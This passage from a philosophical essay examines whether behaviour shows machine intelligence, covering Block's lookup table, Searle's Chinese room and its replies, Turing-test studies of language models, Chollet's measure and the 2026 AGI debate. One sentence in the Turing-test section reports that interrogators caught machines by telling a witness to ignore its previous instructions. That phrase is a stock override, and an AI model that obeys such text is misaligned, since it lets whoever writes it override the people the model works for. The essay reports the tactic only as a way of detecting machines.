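Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, used the table to work out what could prevent a computer from passing the Turing test. He assumed that nobody would need to exchange more than 10^20 bits with someone before deciding that they were conscious. A table of all conversations up to that length would be finite, so a computer could in principle follow it. Any obstacle must therefore be the amount of time or memory a computer would need. Every program that passes might still have to be about as wasteful as the table, but Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this. Language models are strong evidence against it, since they can converse for hours and fit on ordinary disks.

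The table also counts against Dreyfus's claim that no digital computer could handle everyday language. A lookup machine would be a digital computer, and it would reply correctly whether "pen" meant a playpen or something to write with, without anyone having stated a rule for deciding which facts are relevant. The programmers would have used their own understanding to work out every case in advance, much as grandmasters had done for the positions stored in Deep Blue. Dreyfus's claim could therefore hold, at most, for digital computers of a practical size.

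### What is left of the argument

Block's example is a good reason to reject the behavioural view as an account of what intelligence is. Someone could still hold that the lookup machine would be intelligent. People's intuitions about an object too big for the universe may not be very reliable, and McDermott gives some reason to distrust them. But anyone who calls the machine intelligent must also say that it understands beagles, even though none of its replies about them is connected to the others.

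Block's example shows much less about machines that people can build, because none of them could store a reply for every possible conversation. If such a machine converses well on subjects its makers could not have prepared for, it must be doing more than retrieving whole replies, though it might still have memorised a good deal. *Representation in large language models* (2025), which examines whether language models work by lookup at all, describes a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. A judge can find gaps like this by asking new questions.

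Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that many courses on the philosophy of AI begin with psychologism, and that GPT-4 can seem like "a thought experiment come to life". But to use Block's argument against a language model, a critic would have to show that the model's processing is too similar to a lookup machine's. Block does not specify in his remarks about richness how similar is too similar.

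## Searle's Chinese room and simulated brains

Block objected to machines that produce sensible replies by looking them up. Searle had argued a year earlier that running a program is never enough to produce understanding, even if the program works out its replies. If Searle was right, a critic can deny that a program makes a machine understand without knowing how the program works.

### The room

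Searle's example was a set of programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could give such answers because they stored general information about restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a machine with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program also explains how people understand it.

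Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English. The rules match Chinese symbols by their shapes and specify which symbols to hand back in response to the third batch. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. They also give him stories and questions in English. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers in Chinese are as convincing as his answers in English, although he understands only the English stories.

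Searle does everything a computer running the program would do, so he concluded that the computer would not understand Chinese either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces his argument to two premises. If strong AI is true, there is a program that would make anything running it understand Chinese. But Searle could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

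Searle concluded that running a program, even the right one, is never enough by itself for thinking or understanding. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do. He expected that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like a human one would think, and he left open whether Martians might think with a different chemistry. He even allowed that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that people think and can be described as running some program.

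In Searle's view, the program lacks intentionality, the feature that makes a belief or desire be about something. The symbols in the room are about hamburgers only for the people outside. A computer may print "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", but the "4" means nothing to the computer. He summarized this by saying that computers have syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) but no semantics (meaning).

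Others had imagined humans running programs before Searle. In 1948 Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing how to play. Anatoly Mickevich published a story in 1961 in which 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

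### The systems reply

The most common objection is that the whole system might understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't. In the room he does the job of a computer's processor, which is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his notes.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. He also thought the reply would imply that far too many things understand. Someone could describe a stomach as processing information, but nobody wants to say that it understands anything.

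John McCarthy answered the point about memorising in an April 1980 draft, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He compared the person to Mr. Hyde and the process in the person's head to Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but Jekyll might, if he meets the other conditions for understanding. The philosopher David Cole made this idea more plausible by considering how Chinese questions such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" would be answered. The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. Anyone who understood the questions would have different memories and opinions from Searle, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not show that nobody understood.

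Daniel Dennett claimed that he understands English but his brain does not. Searle retorted that this was like saying he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett replied that Searle had chosen his verb carefully, and suggested substituting "eat" or "enjoy". A person can enjoy a pizza although no organ in the body does.

Searle's answer about memorising does not refute the systems reply. As Jack Copeland pointed out, parts of the brain may solve difficult equations when someone catches a cricket ball, even if that person could not solve them. A process inside a person can therefore do something that the person can't. But this shows only that the system might understand. Searle complained, fairly, that his opponents' only reason for thinking the system did understand was that it gave the right answers, when the dispute was about whether right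 answers are enough to show understanding.

### The robot reply

The program in the room has never had any contact with a hamburger. Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Its symbols might then get their meaning from its interactions with the things they stand for.

Searle thought this reply gave up strong AI because it adds a connection with the outside world to the program. He also thought the connection would not produce understanding. He imagined sitting inside the robot, receiving some of the Chinese symbols from its camera and handing out others that moved its limbs. If nobody told him this, he would still only be matching shapes.

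According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough to have beliefs. But he thought Searle had shown only that putting a man in the robot's head is the wrong way to connect symbols to the world. Fodor and others later tried to work out the right connection. Roughly, a state inside a machine might represent kiwis if the presence of kiwis causes it in the right way, whatever the machine is made of.

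Fodor was right that one bad connection between symbols and the world does not rule out all the others. However, defending machine understanding this way means accepting Searle's stated conclusion, because the understanding would depend on more than the program. The robot reply also differs from Dreyfus's view of the body, though the two may sound alike. Dreyfus expected a machine without a body to give wrong answers, whereas the robot reply is about what makes right answers meaningful.

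### The brain simulator reply

Suppose instead that a program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the stories and answering questions. It seems hard to say that the speaker understands and the machine does not, when the same pattern of activity occurs in both.

Searle replaced the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous set of water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. The man looks up which valves to turn, and Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man, the pipes, nor the two together would understand Chinese. He argued that the program copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm does not leave anyone wet.

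The comparison with rain works only if understanding depends on what a system is made of. Some things don't depend on material, since an artificial heart pumps blood and a calculator simulated on a computer gives the same sums as a real one. David Chalmers proposed that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Searle could reply that the sums have meaning only for the user, but he would then be relying on his view of meaning to support the comparison.

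The water pipes are also a weaker example than the room. In the room, Searle could appeal to his own failure to understand Chinese, but nobody knows from experience what it is like to be a set of pipes. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared his reasoning to that of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate much too slowly to be visible. People may find it equally hard to recognise understanding in slow-moving water.

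Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different difficulty by imagining surgeons who replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. He suggested that, on Searle's view, the person would keep talking normally but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. That is hard to believe, though Searle could reply that the chips might have the brain's powers, since he had left open whether other materials could. But he could not argue that running the right program was enough to give the chips those powers.

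### Dreyfus, Searle and Block

Dreyfus, Searle and Block all raised objections to AI, but they disagreed about what would be wrong with a machine that conversed well. Dreyfus was Searle's colleague at Berkeley, and Searle thanked both him and Block for discussing the Chinese room.

| | Dreyfus | Searle | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a program of rules for symbols behave intelligently? | He doubted it | He granted it for the sake of argument | Yes, in principle |
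| If it did, would something still be missing? | He left this open | Yes, the program alone would not give it understanding | Only if it had the wrong kind of processing |
| Could a better kind of program remove the objection? | Yes, if it behaved well enough | No | Yes |

Searle's argument would not change if machines did everything that Dreyfus thought they couldn't. It also applies to neural networks that run on digital computers, since they too are programs.

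Searle and Block differ over which programs they object to. Searle thought that no method a program used would be enough, and wrote that he was claiming more than that two machines can give the same answers by different methods. Block thought that intelligence depends on the method. He held that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, even some in which a little person does the manipulating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Block among the first to press the systems reply, and in 1980 he complained that Searle's argument depended on intuitions that certain things do not think.

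The room may be persuasive partly because readers picture the rules as a phrase book with an answer beside each question, which would make the room much like Block's lookup machine. A program that kept track of the man, the hamburger and the bill would be harder to dismiss, and Searle's conclusion must hold for that program too.

### Simulating a person

Block gave his own examples of machines that might behave like a person without thinking, to show that some unintelligent machines might satisfy Dennett's condition about avoiding an explosion of search.

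One machine Block imagined begins with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in a person's body. It calculates how the particles would move as light and sound reached the person, and uses the results to control a robot. (Block assumed Newton's physics to keep the example simple.) The robot would discuss philosophy just as the person would, but Block thought the machine would only be calculating particle paths to mimic someone doing philosophy. It could run for a decade on the same equipment it would need for an hour, because it would keep solving the same equations.

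Block admitted that these calculations might be beyond any computer, so he described two machines he thought were closer to being possible. One uses a theory of the brain to calculate changes in the person's neurons. The other uses a theory of the person's psychology to work out what the person would think and say.

To strengthen the intuition about the psychological machine, Block replaced its computer with a tiny, intelligent person who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing the psychology of the person the robot imitates. Someone asks the robot in English, "Who is your favorite philosopher?" A mechanism describes the sound of the question to the little person, who works out from the manual that the imitated person would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it. The little person understands neither the question nor the answer. Block concluded that the robot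 seems to simulate someone's thoughts without thinking them.

He presented this only as a sketch of an argument, and said that the machines were "arguably" unintelligent. He called the lookup machine unintelligent mainly because its processing is so simple, but that reason does not apply to these machines. He suggested instead that the states inside the psychological machine do not cause one another in the way that a person's mental states do.

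This is more convincing for some of the machines than for others. Suppose the task is to predict how a pupil will add 27 and 35. The particle machine could predict that the pencil will draw "62" without ever adding 7 and 5. A machine that followed the pupil's psychology might have to work out that the pupil gets 12, writes 2 and carries 1, and then gets 6 from 2, 3 and 1. It is hard to see how it could do this without doing the sum. A detailed simulation of someone's reasoning may therefore be a kind of reasoning, even if a simulation of the person's atoms is not.

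### Lycan's objection

In an earlier argument, Block had imagined a robot controlled by an army of people, each carrying out one small part of a program that describes a person. He thought it absurd that this robot could have a mind. William Lycan objected that this intuition came from looking at the robot on too small a scale. He asked readers to imagine shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's sensory cortex, a part of the brain that deals with sensation. They would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it just as absurd that this had anything to do with an experience, even though the person they were inside was having one.

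Block agreed that the comparison changes people's intuitions. He answered with a version in which one little person does the whole job by attending to different columns of a table on the wall. He thought that with only one worker, nobody could overlook the whole by focusing on the parts. But the reader still watches that worker carry out one step at a time, and the robot's conversation is no easier to see in those steps.

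Lycan's objection also weakens the Chinese room, because Searle asks readers to judge the whole system from the position of the man following the rules. But the objection does not show that the room or the robot thinks, since a factory also looks different from inside one of its machines and has no mind at any scale. Block himself concluded that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate, and that philosophers should find out where an intuition comes from before relying on it.

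### Can intelligence and understanding come apart?

A defender of the behavioural view could accept Searle's conclusion about understanding and reply that the behavioural view is about intelligence. Whether this reply works depends on what understanding is.

If intelligence meant only skill at solving problems, a machine could easily have it without understanding. A chess program can find excellent moves without knowing what a game is. But the behavioural view is about having thought or reason, and a thought has to be about something. If none of a machine's symbols meant anything to it, it could hardly be reasoning about whether a man ate his hamburger. Searle also connected understanding with thinking when he wrote that no program is sufficient by itself for thinking. A successful Chinese room argument about understanding in this sense would therefore refute the behavioural view as well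 as strong AI.

Understanding can also mean a conscious experience, such as the feeling of suddenly seeing what a sentence means. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, separate this from functional understanding, which a machine has if it performs a task at least as well as a human expert. They imagine a chatbot called Z that excels in every possible test of language, apparently without any experience. By their definitions, Z has functional understanding but not conscious understanding. They think disagreements about whether language models understand are often about whether understanding requires consciousness.

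If the room lacks only consciousness, Searle's argument does not refute the behavioural view, which does not require an intelligent machine to feel anything. Searle increasingly described his argument as being about consciousness. In 2010 he said he had shown that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support the claim about consciousness. Searle also came to hold that an unconscious state can be mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubted that many cognitive scientists cared whether states that fail this condition count as mental.

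Z does not settle the dispute with Block either. Goldstein and Stanovsky argue, much as Shieber did, that Z could not be a lookup table, but Block's simulators calculate their replies instead of storing them. Even if a psychological simulator did as well as a person in every test, people would still disagree about whether it was thinking.

As Searle describes it, understanding need not affect behaviour. Some critics find this suspicious because natural selection favours animals for what they do, so it is unclear why animals that understand would have evolved instead of animals that merely act as if they did. This problem is smaller than it looks, because understanding may be how brains produce intelligent behaviour even if machines could produce it without understanding, just as birds need wings to fly even though helicopters can fly without them.

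The Chinese room counts against the behavioural view only if the whole system lacks the kind of understanding that thought requires, and Searle did not show that it lacks this. Block's lookup machine is a better counterexample because its stored replies have no effect on one another. By contrast, a program good enough for Searle's room might use what it had worked out about a burned hamburger in a story to answer a later question about the tip.

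## Language models judged by their behaviour

Searle only supposed that a program could answer questions as well as a native speaker. With language models, people can test what such programs can do. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of human writing. Its developers then train it further by rewarding the kinds of answer they want. Researchers have tested these models with Turing's game and with tasks that have little to do with conversation, but they still disagree about whether good results are evidence of intelligence.

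### Chatbots before language models

Computer programs fooled some people long before any program could discuss anything sensibly. Joseph Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months in the mid-1960s, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities.

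From 1991 to 2019, the organisers of the annual Loebner Prize contest gave a bronze medal to the most convincing chatbot. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) report in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that no program ever won the silver medal, which required fooling half the judges in a three-player game. In 2014 the organisers of a different event announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, because it had convinced a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. They had mistaken Turing's prediction about the year 2000 for a pass mark. Eugene's programmers had also presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its odd English and ignorance.

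Judges who talk to one contestant at a time have to compare it with an imagined person, and may be too ready to call any contestant human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test. Judges took GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, for a human in 54% of five-minute conversations, and ELIZA in 22%. They recognised real people as human more often than they took either program for one.

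### Three-party tests

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used a harder version of the test that was closer to Turing's. An interrogator typed messages to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. If nobody could tell them apart, interrogators would choose the machine about half the time. The players were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness, which gave 1,023 games.

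Some of the language models received only background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also instructed to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen later ran 15-minute games with another 205 people from Prolific. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. The table shows how often interrogators chose each machine as the human.

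| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a real person 73% of the time. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time, which shows they were not simply guessing. Without a persona, no language model passed reliably. The Prolific players could not clearly tell GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 from people, but the undergraduates could.

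On the behavioural view, the capacity of the whole system counts, including the persona the researchers wrote for it. One might object that they did part of the machine's work, but a few paragraphs about slang and shyness could not supply the ability to hold a conversation, and an actor also needs to be told which part to play. The models did badly, however, when they had to work out for themselves how to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen suggested that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

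The interrogators' questions are a bigger reason for caution, because they made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing error. Some correctly picked out the person because they did not know something that any AI would know. Even ELIZA won some games because its replies were rude or sarcastic, which interrogators did not expect from an AI.

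Jones and Bergen concluded that the Turing test measures how humanlike a witness seems, rather than intelligence directly. This fits their finding that GPT-4.5 did better than people, because a machine can match an interrogator's idea of a person more closely than many people do. Daniel Dennett defended the test on the assumption that judges would probe aggressively, but most of these interrogators did not.

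### A stricter version of Turing's game

Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They objected that earlier researchers had imposed time limits and compared machines with chance, whereas Turing had compared the machine's game with one in which a man pretends to be a woman. They therefore ran both games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with 37 valid trials of each and no time limit. Interrogators correctly identified the man and the woman in 16 trials (43%), and the person and the machine in 36 (97%).

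The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023. The prompt told it to play a student at the university, answer in formal language in at most two sentences, and often make grammatical mistakes, which seems an odd way for a student to chat. Since a persona made such a large difference in San Diego, the prompt may explain much of the failure. When GPT-4o played there without a persona, interrogators correctly identified the human in nearly four games out of five.

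The New Zealand researchers suggested that time limits might explain why earlier machines had passed. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to decide in the machine's game and 24 in the other. The researchers found no significant effect of a game's length on accuracy, but interrogators made only one mistake in the machine's game, so an effect would have been very hard to detect. GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 still passed in the 15-minute games in San Diego, which also counts against the explanation. Interrogators might still catch these models if they had unlimited time.

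Temtsin and colleagues' other game helps in judging the San Diego tests. Interrogators did no better than chance at telling the man from the woman, so Turing's standard and the 50% standard were nearly the same. The two experiments are therefore easy to reconcile. GPT-4-Turbo failed with one prompt, and newer models passed with a better one. Temtsin and colleagues' claim that their result may apply to other language models looks weak, since they tested only one.

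### Proofs and paid work

Language models have also done things that don't involve pretending to be human. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version that a computer can check line by line. The theorem also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle around, in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

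In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson described that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem is about two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians know quick methods for finding the determinant of a large table. The theorem shows that no such method exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

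These proofs are better evidence of reasoning than any casual conversation. The models could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had solved these problems before. The models were trained on a great deal of mathematics and could reuse its methods, as human mathematicians do.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced a test of a wider range of skills in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). They gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as product designs and animations, and asked whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

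The same figure means that the best reported agent fell short on nearly three projects in five. That is a real gap, but the comparison is demanding because each project compares the agent with a specialist in that kind of work, and no human freelancer could do well in all of them.

### Chollet's measure

A high test score could come from general ability or from extensive practice on similar tasks. For this reason, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a task is not itself intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

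His full formula averages over many tasks and ways of training. Without the weights for these, the contribution of one task is

GD / (P + E).

Each of the terms is a fraction of the shortest program that would solve the task to the required standard:

- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the part of that program that is still missing from the simplest program that handles the training examples.
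- P, for priors, is the part that the system already contains before training.
- E, for experience, is the relevant information that the system gets from training.

Suppose two systems end up equally good at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both got four tenths of the solution from practice, but one began with a tenth of it and the other with six tenths. The first scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4), or 1, and the second scores 0.5/(0.6 + 0.4), or 0.5. The first scores twice as high because it reached the same skill after starting with less of the solution.

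Chollet's definition depends on a system's history as well as its behaviour. Calculating P requires knowing what the system contained at the start, and two systems that behave identically from now on can score differently because of their pasts. Legg and Hutter's measure would always give those two systems the same score. Chollet's definition is still not quite Block's psychologism, because it considers what information a system began with and received, but not how the system processes it. A lookup machine would score poorly under Chollet's definition because its programmers put in the whole solution at the start.

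Chollet also devised the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test scored on behaviour alone. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the change that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so factual knowledge should help little. In a later version, ARC-AGI-3, the player enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human players.

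When the ARC Prize Foundation launched this version of its benchmark in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he reported a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard set-up.

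These scores are good evidence that the models can work out unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people, but they do not show that the models would do well under Chollet's definition. The test counts only the actions a player takes during a game, whereas the definition also counts all the knowledge and experience the system had beforehand. For a language model, that includes training on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

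The difference between 70.3% and 100% also raises a question about what is being tested, because the model was the same but the software around it was different. A philosopher in the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complained that nobody had said what the supposedly intelligent "it" is, since companies decide where one model ends and the next begins. The complaint is fair, but a supporter of the behavioural view can answer it by naming a particular model with particular instructions and tools, and judging the capacity of that combination.

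### General intelligence as the best explanation

In February 2026, before most of these results, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that language models already had general intelligence. They used a common definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They did not require a system to be perfect, master every subject, work as a human mind does, or surpass people, because nobody requires these things of a person.

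Erika Johnson, describing the article for the University of California, explains that the evidence comes in three tiers. A machine reaches the lowest tier by conversing adequately, and the next by winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues thought the leading models had reached the lower two. The proofs from later in the year are at least a start on the highest tier, though so far only in mathematics and closely related subjects.

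According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues point out that when people judge one another's intelligence, they "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" rather than look inside one another's heads. This is most plausible as an inference to the best explanation. Suppose a new colleague explains a contract, corrects a spreadsheet and finds the gap in a proof. She might have learned a separate trick for each task, but a general ability explains all three more simply, and separate tricks become a less plausible explanation with every new kind of task she handles.

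Critics of language models offer an alternative explanation, that the models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding and should therefore fail on truly new problems. A commenter at Leiter Reports similarly claimed that language models only interpolate, or fill in gaps between their training examples, and do not extrapolate beyond them.

Another commenter there replied that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation breaks down outside simple cases. If each example is a single number, a new one will usually lie between two old ones, but a language model's inputs have thousands of dimensions. Suppose a new input has a 99% chance of lying within the range of earlier examples on any one dimension. With 1,000 independent dimensions, the chance that it lies within the range on all of them is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.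 Nearly every new input would then count as extrapolation. So "they only interpolate" is not yet a clear objection, though this does not prove that the models reason.

The article was less convincing about agency. It admitted that the models of the time did not set their own goals, and compared them to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that general intelligence might require forming new goals in new situations, and that the article had hardly argued against this. He seems right that it hardly argued the point. But the ability he describes is an ability to behave in certain ways, so a machine could be tested for it.

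They also had a reply to anyone who, like Chollet, cares how fast a system learns. A chess master who took ten years to get that good, they wrote, is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of chess skill, but most people would still think the faster learner had more talent, and Chollet uses "intelligence" to mean something like talent.

### Knowing where the behaviour came from

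The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied at Daily Nous that a machine's origin is relevant evidence. He argued that people apply the idea of intelligence first to themselves, and then to others whom they have reason to think are doing something similar. Part of that reason is knowing that an essay came from someone with a normal human brain and no phone. He compared this to a shopper who can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but who needs more than a glance if they know that people have put a lot of effort into making imitation apples. He concluded that asking for more evidence from a machine is sound reasoning, not bias.

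He is right, and the behavioural view can accommodate this, because here the mechanism serves as evidence. But his comparison also shows how more behaviour can overcome the doubt. Suppose a shop has 99 wax apples for every real one. Half of all real apples contain a seed that will sprout, and someone has hidden such a seed in one wax apple in 10,000. A real apple is therefore 5,000 times as likely as a wax one to yield a sprouting seed. If an apple yields one, the odds shift from 99 to 1 against its being real to about 50 to 1 in favour. Small talk is like a glance at the apple, since an imitation can easily pass. A proof of a conjecture that had defeated experts for decades is more like the sprouting seed, because an imitation is much less likely to produce one.

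When another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could be good enough by itself to establish intelligence, he answered "No, of course not" and gave the lookup table as his reason. The table is a good reason to distinguish output from intelligence, but output can still be strong evidence of intelligence. Maudlin added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which he needed to show.

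### Two black boxes

Alfredo Vannacci (2026) took the argument about origins further in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*. He objected that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes, which others can judge only by their output. In his view, only the human mind is a black box, because engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. He argued that this principle explains what the models do without any need to assume understanding or intelligence. He wrote that establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

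The known principle probably does not explain very much. Saying that a model predicts text describes only part of its training, since developers also reward it for good answers. Neither fact explains how it found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, just as evolution's favouring animals that had more offspring does not explain how a mathematician found one. Leon Bergen, the linguist among Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Researchers have begun to study what happens inside the models, and those studies might provide an alternative to intelligence as the explanation.

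Vannacci's requirement also rules out every physical system. By the same reasoning, a complete science of the brain would show that people are not intelligent, as in Turing's comparison of the mind to an onion. Vannacci could answer that people are exempt because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then the requirement would apply only to newcomers. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, whom Melanie Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, compared the arrival of ChatGPT to that of a space alien who could talk with people. If a real alien arrived and humans worked out how its brain functioned, it would be strange to stop calling it intelligent for that reason.

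### Similar answers from different processes

In the most detailed reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argued that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and could then do the same with new photographs. This does not show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

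The critics are right that a pigeon can sort photographs without having an idea of a person, but we know this from the pigeon's other behaviour, since it cannot do most of the things that someone with that idea can do. The critics' own standards for general intelligence are flexibility, reliability and success in unfamiliar conditions, which are all ways of behaving. They also cite with approval Legg and Hutter's definition, which does not depend on mechanism. They have a good argument against relying on a few well-known tests, for which companies can train their models directly, but not against judging intelligence by behaviour.

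For evidence about language models, they turn to *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, a study that Quattrociocchi co-wrote. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable, and compared the results with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess sites by fixed criteria. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse with reliable sites, and two models rejected about a third of these. The models were more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right.

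The models did almost as well when they were given only a site's web address. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the home page and 0.78 without it. This is good evidence that the models relied heavily on what they had already learned about a site rather than on the content of its home page. A person who had heard of the newspaper might also rely on what they already knew.

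The researchers then gave the same procedure to 50 Italian volunteers and to a system of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both had to choose and rank five of six criteria, look at a site's home page and up to two articles, rate the site on each criterion, and give a verdict. Both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked openness about ownership near the top, as professional fact-checkers do, while the volunteers often ranked it last and cared more about tone and writing style.

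The critics need a case where people and models gave the same answers for different reasons, and the study does not provide one. On the 27 Italian sites that both groups assessed, the agents rejected 77% of those the volunteers considered reliable. The volunteers' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's, and the agents' were closer. Different methods led to different answers, as one would expect on the behavioural view.

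Loru and colleagues also inferred the methods from the criteria that the agents ranked and, in the larger study, from the keywords that models gave as reasons. These rankings and keywords are also behaviour. The researchers suggest that people reached "factual accuracy" by understanding the content and the models by associating words, but the rankings do not distinguish between these possibilities.

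Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the results somewhat differently, saying that people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence was mixed, while the models gave confident answers. The main text of the published article does not report this, and the volunteers had to answer yes or no, so they could not have withheld judgement. If models are overconfident when the evidence is mixed, that would be a fault in their judgement, and testers could find it by giving them such evidence and recording their answers.

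### Claims that later results have overtaken

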